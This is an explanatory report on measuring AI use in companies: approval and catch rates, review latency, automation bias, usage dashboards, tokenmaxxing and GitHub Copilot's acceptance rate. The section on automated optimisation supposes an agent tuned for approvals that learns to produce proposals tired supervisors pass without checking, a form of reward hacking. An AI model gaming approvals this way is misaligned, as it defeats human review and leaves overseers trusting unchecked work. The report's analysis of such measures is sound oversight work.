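# Operational telemetry for AI in companies: what approval rates, review time and latency show about healthy use

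## What companies record about AI use, and what the numbers can show

Operational telemetry is the set of records that a computer system produces automatically in ordinary work. Companies collect it from AI assistants, which answer questions and draft text, and from AI agents, which also take actions such as editing a file or issuing a refund. The records cover what the system proposed, whether a person approved it, what the person changed, how long each step took and what went wrong. Companies use them to control costs and trace faults, and also as evidence about people, particularly whether staff check the AI's work or merely pass it on.

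That evidence matters because AI can produce a large volume of work. Stripe, a payments company, reports merging more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, 2026). Such a count doesn't show whether reviewers spent an hour reading a change or approved it with a single click. It also doesn't show whether the use of AI is healthy, meaning that people rely on the AI where it is right, catch its mistakes, and produce better work.

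*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), surveys how organisations monitor AI systems after release. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Operational monitoring covers infrastructure, including how fast a model answers and how often it is down. Human-factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including approvals, edits and review times. The survey suggests that human factors are relatively underexplored. Workshop participants listed underused telemetry among the gaps. The literature offers no standard set of measures, so two companies that both report an "acceptance rate" may have counted different things.

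### One proposal, from request to result

In an invented case, a clerk in an accounts department asks an AI agent to settle a supplier's complaint about an invoice. The agent proposes a credit of €400, and company rules require a supervisor to approve credits.

| Step | What the company can log | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Time, user, text or length of the request | |
| AI output | The proposed credit, the model, how long it worked | Response latency |
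| Wait | When the item entered the supervisor's queue and when the supervisor opened it | Queue time |
| Human look | How long the supervisor had the item in view, which documents they opened | Active review time |
| Decision | Approve or reject, and who or what decided | Approval rate |
| Edit | The difference between the draft and the version used | Edit rate |
| Later result | A reversed credit, a second complaint, an audit finding | Outcome measure |

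The approval rate is the share of AI proposals that a person approves, out of all those submitted for a decision. The acceptance rate is a looser measure, the share of suggestions shown to a user that the user takes, such as the code completions that appear while a programmer types. A programmer can ignore a completion, perhaps without reading it, and keep working, whereas a proposal awaiting approval blocks the work until somebody answers. The edit rate is the share of AI drafts that a person changes before using them. If the supervisor cuts the credit to €340 and then approves it, the case counts toward both the approval rate and the edit rate, and a company that looks only at approvals will record it as a success for the agent without seeing the correction.

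Commercial products already log most of these steps. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, records separate events for the user's prompt, each request to the model and its duration, each decision to permit or refuse an action, and the action's result. A shared identifier links these events to the prompt that triggered them. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, exports similar events. Cowork always includes the prompt's text, while Claude Code removes it unless an administrator asks for it. Without that text, an auditor can still count decisions but has much less information for judging them.

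The decision event also has a field for the source of the decision, which analysts need to calculate an approval rate correctly. Claude Code logs "accept" both when a user clicks yes and when a project setting, a company policy or an earlier grant allows the action without a prompt. Only the source field distinguishes these cases. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, rules automatically allow 900, and users approve 90 of the remaining 100. Dividing all "accept" records by all decisions gives 99%, but the approval rate, which counts only users' decisions, is 90%. Refusals need similar care because Claude Code also logs a rejection when a user dismisses a prompt without answering.

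The last row of the table, outcome measures, is the hardest to fill. These measures record what happened afterwards, such as a reverted change, an incident or a successful appeal, and the data usually arrives weeks later in a different system. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists what a company would need to record for AI-generated research and engineering work: whether and how a person reviewed the output, how far AI helped with that review, what defects the output had, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, between review and production, or after production. When a defect was found is the most useful of these, because it separates the defects reviewers caught from those they missed, which a total defect count does not do.

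### Three things called latency

Suppose the clerk sends the request at 10:00:00 and the agent finishes its proposal at 10:00:20. The supervisor, who has been in a meeting, opens it at 11:30:20, looks at it for 45 seconds and approves it at 11:31:05. Response latency, the time the AI system takes to answer, is 20 seconds. Queue time, the time the item waits for a reviewer, is 90 minutes. Active review time, the time the reviewer spends looking at the item, is 45 seconds, less than 1% of the 91 minutes the clerk waits.

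A company that reports only the total time cannot tell why it changed. The total may fall because the company bought faster servers, added a second supervisor, or had a supervisor who stopped reading the items. Response latency mainly reflects how the computer systems perform. Long queues point to a shortage of reviewers or poor routing. Only active review time measures the examination itself, and it can also fall for a harmless reason, since people get quicker at familiar items.

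It is also the hardest of the three to log. Claude Code times the wait for a user's permission separately from the execution of the action, but that wait includes time when the user isn't looking at the command, so it mixes queue time with active review time. Claude Code also keeps a count of active time that leaves out idle periods. This count is a running total with no identifier linking it to a particular prompt, so a company cannot use it to determine how long anyone considered a given decision.

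Adding up the time spent in each stage can also mislead. Armesto and Kolb's conceptual paper *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) rejects this simple sum as a measure of the time from a request to an authorised action, because stages overlap. For example, an agent may keep searching while it waits for a supervisor to answer its question. The paper proposes a trace that records each event's type, start time and finish time. A company that stores these times can work out afterwards which delays overlapped.

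### A thousand proposed actions

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and three reviewers each review all 1,000. Reviewer A approves everything. Reviewer B rejects 30 actions, 8 of them harmful. Reviewer C also rejects 30, chosen at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions approved | 1,000 | 970 | 970 |
| Approval rate | 100% | 97% | 97% |
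| Harmful actions stopped | 0 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 80% | 3% |
| Harmless actions rejected | 0 | 22 | 29.7 |
| Harmful actions let through | 10 | 2 | 9.7 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposals that the reviewer stops. C rejects 3% of all actions and so, on average, 3% of the harmful ones, or 0.3 harmful actions per run. In roughly three out of four runs, C stops no harmful actions. But B and C have the same approval rate, so a manager who saw only that figure would rate them equally.

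A little algebra explains why. Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

approval rate = 1 − [h × c + (1 − h) × f].

For B this is 1 − (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.022), or 97%. Because h is only 1%, raising the catch rate from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by just one percentage point, and the effect would be even smaller if h were lower. Raising the share of harmless actions that are rejected by one percentage point lowers the approval rate by about as much.

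The catch rate is also limited because it ignores needless rejections. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 actions would score 100% and make the agent useless. Healthy use includes letting good work through, so B's 22 needless rejections count against B.

A company also can't compute the catch rate from ordinary logs, since nobody has labelled the 10 harmful actions in advance. One remedy is a seeded test, in which the company plants known bad items among real ones and builds them to have no effect if the reviewer approves them. It can then divide the number caught by the number planted. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If B stops 8 of 10 planted items, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%; with 40 out of 50, it narrows to between about 66% and 90%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test can overstate the catch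 rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, includes the same caution about its own experiments.

### When a high approval rate is good news

Reviewer A's record of 1,000 approvals looks damning only because we know from the example that 10 of the actions were harmful. If the agent had proposed no harmful actions, a reviewer who read every line and made no mistakes would also have approved all 1,000, and the two reviewers' decision records would be identical.

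*Counting the Bandages* reports such a case, with an AI model as the reviewer. The reviewer had no information about the drafter, checked every line of 20 AI-written drafts, and corrected nothing. The drafts seem to have needed no correction, since the drafting model made no natural errors across 140 briefs.

If each brief has a probability q of containing an error, the chance of finding none in n independent audits is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/q. So if 140 audited briefs contain no errors, a company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.1%. To justify ending review of a type of work because fewer than 1 in 1,000 items contain errors, it would need about 3,000 audits of that type, all without errors. Reviewer A's approvals would not count toward this total because A did not audit the work.

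Detecting rubber-stamping, or approval without examination, therefore requires evidence beyond the approval rate. Hsu and colleagues sensibly require such evidence in their scheme for classifying AI agents in finance. An agent that needs human approval for every material action belongs in a lower tier of autonomy, but only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, they move the agent up a tier, even if its settings require approval. They suggest looking at the distribution of approval times, the edit and rejection rates, and the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch. The proposal is a working draft without trial results.

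Comparing the number of approvals with the time reviewers have can also show whether proper checks were possible. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when institutions have more reviews than their reviewers can handle, approvals and reported throughput continue as before, but real examination stops. A reviewer who has six hours a day for the task and approves 400 items spends at most 54 seconds on each, on average. If a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer can properly check at most 120 of those items.

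### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to rubber-stamp AI output even when they are neither lazy nor overloaded. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The founding work comes from aviation. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues described the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). Researchers distinguish two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

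Linda Skitka, who worked closely with Mosier, tested both on 80 students in a simulated flying task, which she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Each student tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

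Students with the aid still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. On average they guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in it is not an obvious explanation for these errors. They were more accurate overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, even though they were less watchful where the aid failed.

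If we treat Skitka's averages as an approval log, they imply that the students followed about 87 of the aid's 94 instructions, more than nine in ten, but resisted only about a third of the wrong ones. Omission errors would not appear in the log, because when the aid missed an event, there was nothing to approve, edit or time. Only an outcome measure or an independent check could reveal the missed event.

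Wrong AI advice also misleads experts, though less than it misleads novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the AI, so these figures describe how doctors respond to advice they believe is automated, not error rates in a hospital.

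Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other information, or they may notice it and discount it. Review time can reveal that people didn't look, but it usually won't reveal that they discounted what they saw. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* fits the first explanation. When it overrated the drafter, it let more errors through, entirely because it checked less. A company should not assume that its staff fail in the same way, so a respectable average review time is weak evidence that they are catching errors.

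### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the version Rao and colleagues quote, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Participants in the NIST workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to monitoring AI.

The three reviewers show how the collapse happens. When there is no target, a 3% rejection rate is at least a hint that the reviewer is paying attention, since people who never look tend to reject nothing. If the company then requires every reviewer to reject at least 3%, Reviewer A can comply by doing what Reviewer C does, which would delay some 30 pieces of good work and add almost no protection. A minimum review time encourages people to leave the item open while they do something else, and a maximum queue time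 encourages quick approvals. Companies can limit the damage with a guardrail measure, a second measure that must not get worse while they improve the first. For example, they might shorten queues only as long as the catch rate in seeded tests holds steady.

Workshop participants also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Dashboards mostly show approvals and timings because these are easy to log, while catch rates and outcomes take planning and labour to measure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining correction rates and review time together with the reasons for rejections, and reading individual cases, because a high correction rate is not in itself good oversight. Reading cases is slow, but it is the most direct way to tell B's rejections from C's.

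### Monitoring and automated optimisation

Companies can use the same log in two ways. In monitoring for improvement, people read the measurements and decide what to change. An analyst might notice that supervisors keep correcting the amount of proposed credits, read twenty of the corrected proposals, find that the agent takes the figure from the wrong column, and ask a developer to fix it. Rao and colleagues describe this kind of loop, in which findings from deployed systems feed back into design and testing. In automated optimisation, software changes the AI system to raise a measured number, and no person decides each change. The software might try many versions of the agent's instructions, keep whichever gets the most approvals, and repeat the process. Goodhart's law applies to both uses, but an analyst can notice that approvals rose because the proposals became harder to check, whereas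 the optimising software has only the number it was built to raise. It may settle on proposals that tired supervisors approve without checking carefully. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not want.

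## Dashboards that count AI use across a company

Software vendors supply dashboards that add up AI activity across teams, because an executive can't read the approvals of thousands of employees one by one. The dashboards show how many people use a tool and how often. Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard does this for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs.

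### Active users and usage tiers

Microsoft counts an employee as an active user after a single intentional Copilot action in the previous 28 days. According to Microsoft's guide to a related usage report, submitting one prompt counts, but opening the Copilot pane in Word doesn't. An automatic summary counts only if the user looks at it. The headline percentage is the share of licensed employees who are active users. It is useful for finding unused licences, but it measures little else.

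ACORD, which sets data standards for the insurance industry, told its staff in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update last 30 days* that 92 of 93 licence holders (98.9%) were active. In the last 28 days, however, 23 of them had used Copilot on five days or fewer and another 31 on six to ten days. Only two had used it on 21 days or more, which ACORD called the target behaviour. Four weeks contain only 20 weekdays, so an employee who used Copilot every weekday would also have to use it at a weekend to meet that target.

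Microsoft also offers measures of frequency. Microsoft's *AI adoption category in Adoption Score* sets a goal of 12 active days in 28, or three a week. An employee with eight active days scores 8/12, or about 67 out of 100, and the company's score is the average over all licence holders. For longer periods, Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Segments* defines five tiers:

| Tier | Use over the past 12 weeks |
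|---|---|
| Power user | Some use in at least 9 weeks, and an average of 15 or more actions a week |
| Habitual user | Some use in at least 9 weeks |
| Novice user | An average of at least one action a week |
| Low user | At least one action |
| Non-user | No actions |

Each employee goes into the highest tier whose conditions they meet. Microsoft bases the nine weeks on research that found a habit takes an average of 66 days to form, and the three spare weeks allow for holidays. Once more than 60% of a company's users are power users, Microsoft suggests a stricter version that requires at least 50 actions a week. The tiers began as a method for analysts, but Microsoft added power-user figures to the dashboard in August 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

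Microsoft puts consistency ahead of volume because, in its data, consistent users use a wider range of Copilot's features and are less likely to stop using it. Continued use matters a good deal to Microsoft because it sells Copilot, but neither finding shows that these users' work has improved.

### Three employees on one dashboard

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla use Copilot only to summarise long email threads. Ana does so once every four weeks, while Ben and Carla each request four summaries every working day. Ben checks the important points against the original emails, but Carla forwards the summaries without reading them.

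| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tier | Low | Power | Power |
| Actions in 28 days | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| "Assisted hours" in 28 days | 0.1 | 8 | 8 |
| Checks the summaries | Sometimes | Yes | No |

All three look the same in the active-user count. The tiers separate Ana from the other two, but no number on the dashboard shows how Ben's habits differ from Carla's, which is the difference a company would most want to see.

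The row for assisted hours uses Microsoft's own estimate of how much time Copilot helped with:

assisted hours = meeting hours summarised + 0.1 × (searches, summaries and drafts).

The factor of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, comes from Microsoft's studies. In one, 163 office workers found information six minutes faster with Copilot; in another, 147 people wrote a blog post six minutes faster. The dashboard can also multiply the hours by an hourly wage, $72 by default, so Ben and Carla would each appear to have produced $576 of value in four weeks. Microsoft calls these figures broad approximations. They can rise when Copilot performs poorly. If it misunderstood Ben and he had to request every summary twice, his assisted hours would double to 16.

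Most of these counts record only the user's request. An older version of Microsoft's documentation explained that the number of actions per user includes the initial prompt but not later steps, such as inserting the drafted text into an email. The current dashboard does count emails sent with Copilot's help, but it doesn't measure how much of the draft the sender changed. There is also a satisfaction rate, the share of thumbs-up among all ratings, but a user might well give a thumbs-up to a summary they hadn't checked.

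### Young's five stages

In *Adoption Telemetry*, Damon Young (2026) proposes a measure of how much a group of employees has changed the way it works. Young works at PolyWise Partners, a consultancy, and invites companies to join trials of the method, so the paper may have a commercial motive. The code and thresholds are public.

Young's starting point is that companies have plenty of users and little deep use. Among the evidence is a study by ActivTrak, a workforce-analytics firm, which tracked more than 120,000 workers. It found that 82% of AI users kept using AI from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their workflows. To show where the others stop, Young divides the process into five stages:

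| Stage | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but no recorded use |
| Attempt | Has used the tool at least once |
| Navigate | Active in at least 3 different weeks |
| Transform | Active in at least 6 weeks; at least 60% of sessions run to 12 or more turns; at least 55% of tasks succeed |
| Embed | Meets the Transform conditions and is active in at least 90% of the weeks since first use |

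The calculation needs a list of everyone with access as well as the usage log, because people who never try the tool don't appear in the log. The success condition excludes employees who use the AI often and at length but mostly fail. The 12-turn condition is a weaker indicator of complex work because, as Young concedes, a long conversation may also mean that the user is struggling.

The thresholds would put the invented employees Ana, Ben and Carla at the same level, Navigate, even though Ana used Copilot only three times in the quarter and Ben and Carla are power users by Microsoft's definition. Ana was active in three of the 12 weeks, which is just enough for Navigate. Ben and Carla are also there because a quick email summary takes far fewer than 12 turns.

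Young would object to applying the stages to three people. The method covers teams, departments or other groups of at least 50, observed for at least 60 days, and never individuals. Young argues that scoring each person would turn the measure into surveillance and damage the trust that honest usage data depends on. Works councils and privacy officers would also rightly refuse it. Microsoft is less strict. Its dashboard hides groups below a minimum size, and Microsoft told customers that an export of weekly data per user replaces names with codes. But its usage report for administrators has a row for every licence holder, with names hidden by default. A company can choose to show the names, within the limits that European and British law places on monitoring staff.

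For each group, Young's software finds the first stage at which too few people move on. It treats an early stage as failed if fewer than 80% of people move on. It also warns of particular patterns and suggests remedies. If nearly everyone uses the tool regularly but only for short tasks, it suggests redesigning the work around the tool rather than buying more licences. If a few enthusiasts account for most of the activity, it suggests having them teach their colleagues, because the apparent success could disappear when one of them resigns.

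Young tested the software on six simulated groups of 167 employees, each followed for 149 days. One group was healthy, the other five each had a built-in problem, and the software identified all six correctly. At least 98% of employees became regular users in both the healthy group and a group with only shallow use, so an ordinary dashboard would have shown both as successes. But 25.1% of the healthy group reached the last two stages, compared with nobody in the shallow group.

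The test also showed that a single score can hide differences between groups. Young combines the stages into a score from 0 to 100, and the shallow group received 49.9. A group that attempted long, complex tasks and failed at most of them received the same score, though its task success rate was 34.5%, against 69.6% in the shallow group. The two groups need different help, so Young advises companies never to report the score by itself.

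These results show that a computer can calculate the stages from ordinary logs and tell the simulated problems apart, but not that the thresholds are right. Young developed the simulated problems and the thresholds together, so the software was detecting patterns that Young had built in. The simulated healthy group was also far healthier than most real ones, with a share of deep users more than ten times ActivTrak's 2%. The test provides no evidence that regular use begins at three weeks rather than two or five. Young acknowledges these limits and outlines a study that would settle the question by classifying real groups, then following them to see whether those at Embed keep their new ways of working and whether the suggested remedies help.

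Many companies can't run the full calculation because its last two stages require a record of whether each task succeeded. According to Young, usage exports for office assistants generally don't include this.

### What happened to the AI's work

Even a complete set of stages would leave Ben and Carla together, because none of the thresholds depends on checking. For agents whose work people review, Young therefore proposes another record, the disposition, which states what became of each piece of the AI's work. It has five possible values:

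- completed without review
- reviewed and accepted
- overridden by a person who preferred their own answer
- escalated to a person, as the system's design intended
- abandoned partway through.

Whether a value is a good sign depends on the company's rules. If a supervisor must approve every supplier credit that the accounts agent proposes, a credit completed without review suggests that somebody has bypassed the control. If the company lets the agent issue credits below €20 by itself, an unreviewed credit below that amount is expected, and a supervisor who opens each one is wasting time.

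Dispositions would reveal problems that usage counts miss or misrepresent. A team may use an agent constantly and override good answers every time, which looks like enthusiasm on a dashboard but is closer to distrust. Another may seem to use its agent only for trivial tasks because the agent lacks permission to finish anything harder. Rubber-stamping is the most worrying case. Young describes a team whose agent completes more and more work without review while defects reach customers or live systems. That team would score highest on the five-stage measure because it has many completed tasks and no overrides.

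The proposal still has a gap where review is compulsory, because Reviewer A's 1,000 unexamined approvals would all count as "reviewed and accepted". Its five values also don't fit edits well, such as when a supervisor reduces a credit before approving it. A sixth value, "accepted with changes", would record these edits.

Young has specified dispositions but hasn't built them into the software. To recognise an override, the software must connect a person's later action to the AI's earlier output, and many systems don't record that link. There are also no published figures for what is normal. The nearest ones come from medicine, where doctors override about 90% of drug-interaction alerts (49% to 96% across studies). These rates are a poor guide to a healthy override rate for an agent, because dismissing a pop-up warning is quite different from reversing finished work. Young declined to simulate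 dispositions because that would mean inventing the numbers and then checking that the software could find them.

### Ranking staff by AI use

Some employers not only count AI use but also make it a goal, which gives employees a reason to game the measure, as Goodhart's law predicts. Technology companies usually measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Using up tokens to look productive is called "tokenmaxxing".

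In the best-documented case, Amazon employees built Kirorank, a leaderboard that scored colleagues by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI programming tool. Some staff gave agents unnecessary tasks to improve their ranking, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* Amazon switched the leaderboard off in May 2026. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that its creators had meant well but it had raised costs. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he said, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026).

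Amazon's announcement said that the leaderboard had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons for the decision were cheating and cost. Some admitted that they had cheated, one after managers complained about that employee's low use of AI. Amazon had assured staff that token use would not affect performance reviews, but Fortune (2026) reports that several still believed managers were watching it. These anonymous accounts can't establish how much of the recorded use was padding.

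In October 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that under the revised guidelines, engineers should judge AI by its effect on customers and the business, because treating AI metrics as performance targets can drive up costs. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports that Amazon concedes the metrics are flawed but maintains that they still count.

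One reasonable argument for usage targets is that they can get employees past their initial reluctance to use a helpful tool. Employees may avoid it because they prefer familiar routines, don't want to spend time learning it, or fear showing that it can do their job. *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an executive who estimated that spending on tokens had risen from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July, and who refused to restrict it for fear that people would stop using AI. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, thinks employers got "carried away" with leaderboards and should measure output instead.

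In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant, or roughly ten per working day. The requirement significantly increased first-time use, but many employees stopped at almost exactly 200 queries, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

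The company then revised the incentives and lowered the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, which let the researchers estimate its effect. The number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall. The change in other work-related queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. That is a surprisingly large gain to come only from time saved on pointless queries, so other parts of the revised incentives may have contributed. A dashboard that counts actions would have shown this improvement as a 30% drop in AI use.

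## GitHub Copilot and the acceptance rate

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant, separate from Microsoft's office assistant, which is also called Copilot. It is made by GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store code and review each other's changes. Its best-known feature is code completion. When a programmer pauses, Copilot predicts what comes next and shows it at the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to insert the suggestion or types something else to dismiss it.

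The editor logs whether the developer accepts each suggestion, and GitHub calculates the acceptance rate from these logs. The rate is more informative than a count of prompts because it reflects how people responded to the AI's output.

### How acceptance became the standard measure

GitHub released Copilot as a free preview in 2021. In early 2022, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, by Ziegler and colleagues, examined which logged measure best matched developers' own sense of being productive. The researchers emailed a survey to 17,420 preview users and matched 2,047 replies to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated 12 statements about their work with Copilot from 1 to 5, and their average rating became their productivity score. The logs tracked each suggestion from when it appeared to ten minutes after the developer accepted it.

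| Stage | Average per respondent over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Moments when a suggestion might have been suitable | 13,085 |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 |
| Unchanged 30 seconds later | 329 |
| Unchanged 10 minutes later | 241 |
| At most lightly edited 10 minutes later | 382 |

The acceptance rate was 504 out of 1,872, or 27%. Its correlation with the productivity score was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That was the highest correlation of any measure in the study, but it is still low, since acceptance accounted for only about 6% of the variation in reported productivity (0.24 squared).

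The survival of accepted code was a worse guide to productivity than the acceptance rate. The researchers had expected it to be better, since a developer who accepts a suggestion and then deletes it has wasted time twice. The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of 0.06 with reported productivity, and after ten minutes the correlation was practically zero. The researchers concluded that "coding is not typing." A suggestion that a developer rewrites may still have supplied the right structure or the name of a forgotten function.

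GitHub's public summary, *Research* (2022), was more enthusiastic, describing a "stark difference" in acceptance between the developers who reported the largest gains and the others. In LeadDev's *The rise – and looming fall – of acceptance rate* (2025), software executives explain that acceptance rate is easy to log and lets a company compare rival tools. Laura Tacho, technology chief of the software-measurement company DX, says that early on it showed whether developers had any use for the suggestions at all, but she now advises against using it as a main measure of productivity.

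Later figures from GitHub, reported in ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*, show that developers accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three. The increase may reflect growing confidence as developers learned to get better suggestions from the tool, but they may also have become less careful, which would raise the rate too.

The acceptance rate can change for reasons unrelated to the tool or to trust. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% at weekends, although GitHub had not changed the model in that period. A manager who sees the rate rise by two points should first check whether the team has switched to a different kind of work.

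### Reported productivity and actual output

The survey measured how productive developers felt, but not how much work they finished or how good it was, so it can't show whether Copilot made them more productive. A person who likes Copilot may accept more suggestions and give it higher ratings even if the work takes as long as before. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 25 people that found no significant correlation between participants' survey answers and the time they took to finish a task. They also cite research in which Copilot greatly reduced completion times, so the developers' impression may well have been right.

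Even when AI makes one developer more productive, it can create more work for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request (a code change submitted for review) had all grown several times faster than their output. The acceptance rate counts the suggestion a developer accepts in a second, but not the hour a colleague may spend finding the bug in it.

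### Accepting wrong suggestions

A more direct test of healthy use is whether people who accept many suggestions also accept bad ones. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students in a first-year programming course an hour to solve one problem with Clover, a completion tool that the researchers had modelled on Copilot. Without the students' knowledge, Clover occasionally planted a suggestion that conflicted with their aim, such as code that subtracted one from a counter that should go up.

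Students who pressed Tab for a larger share of suggestions also accepted a larger share of the planted bad suggestions, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of this is automatic, since a student who accepts everything must accept the bad suggestions too. But students could have accepted many good suggestions and still refused the planted ones, and the strength of the correlation suggests that few did. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to accept fewer planted ones, but that relationship was much weaker (−0.26).

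Frequent acceptance and failure on the planted suggestions were only weakly correlated with the number of tests the students' final programs passed (−0.10 and −0.17, respectively). One likely reason is that students could run the program, see a test fail and fix the line. Accepting first and checking afterwards is reasonable when good tests are available, but an acceptance log doesn't show whether anyone checked. The study covered a single exercise in one course, so the figures may not apply to professional programmers.

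It also shows how much the acceptance rate depends on its definition. The average student was shown about 73 suggestions. The student inserted 17 with Tab and left them alone, inserted another 18 and immediately edited or deleted them, typed out one by hand, and ignored the rest. Hutchison and colleagues count only suggestions that the student left unmodified, which gives an acceptance rate of about 25%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a paper from the programming software maker JetBrains, counts every press of Tab, which would give the same students a rate of about 48%.

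### GitHub's change of course

Ziegler and colleagues themselves warned against using acceptance as the sole criterion of quality, because a company could raise the rate by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the second half only after the developer accepted the first. Suppose Copilot shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 30. If it halves them, it shows 100 first halves and 30 second halves. Developers who wanted the whole suggestion accept both parts, which makes 60 acceptances out of 130, or 46%. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, but the developers get the same code and must press Tab twice as often.

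*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) reports a similar finding by Mozannar and colleagues that optimising for acceptance produces shorter and typically less useful suggestions. In 2025 GitHub acknowledged in *The road to better completions* that it had built the original Copilot to achieve the highest possible acceptance rate, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Developers also complained that the suggestions didn't meet their needs. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures as well, above all accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that developers accept and then keep.

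An invented comparison shows the difference:

| | Short suggestions | Longer suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Characters in each | 10 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 30% |
| Characters accepted | 400 | 1,200 |
| Share of those characters kept | 100% | 80% |
| Characters accepted and retained | 400 | 960 |

Developers accept the short suggestions at a higher rate and never have to correct them. The longer ones leave more than twice as much code in the file, even though developers reject 70 of them and delete a fifth of what they accept.

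This change of measure does not contradict the 2022 survey, in which survival was a poor guide to how productive people felt. Ziegler and colleagues compared developers who were all using the same model, whereas GitHub needed to choose between models that might write suggestions of different lengths. The acceptance rate is a poor basis for that choice because it counts a closing bracket and a complete function as one suggestion each.

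Other companies also measure what happens to the text. *Mellum* (2025), a paper on JetBrains' completion model, pairs the acceptance rate with the share of all code in the editor that came from completion. *Smart Paste* (2025), a paper on a Google tool that adjusts pasted code, reports that 58% of the characters the tool adds are still there after 30 minutes, compared with 54% for ordinary completion.

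### The new model and its tests

GitHub's new completion model increased the number of suggested characters that developers accepted and kept by 20%, raised the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut response latency by 35%. GitHub doesn't give the starting values. If the 12% is a relative increase, an acceptance rate of 30%, for example, would become 33.6%. If Copilot also showed as many suggestions as before, the higher acceptance rate would explain more than half of the gain in retained characters. The rest, about 7% more retained text per accepted suggestion, would come from suggestions that were longer or needed less deletion.

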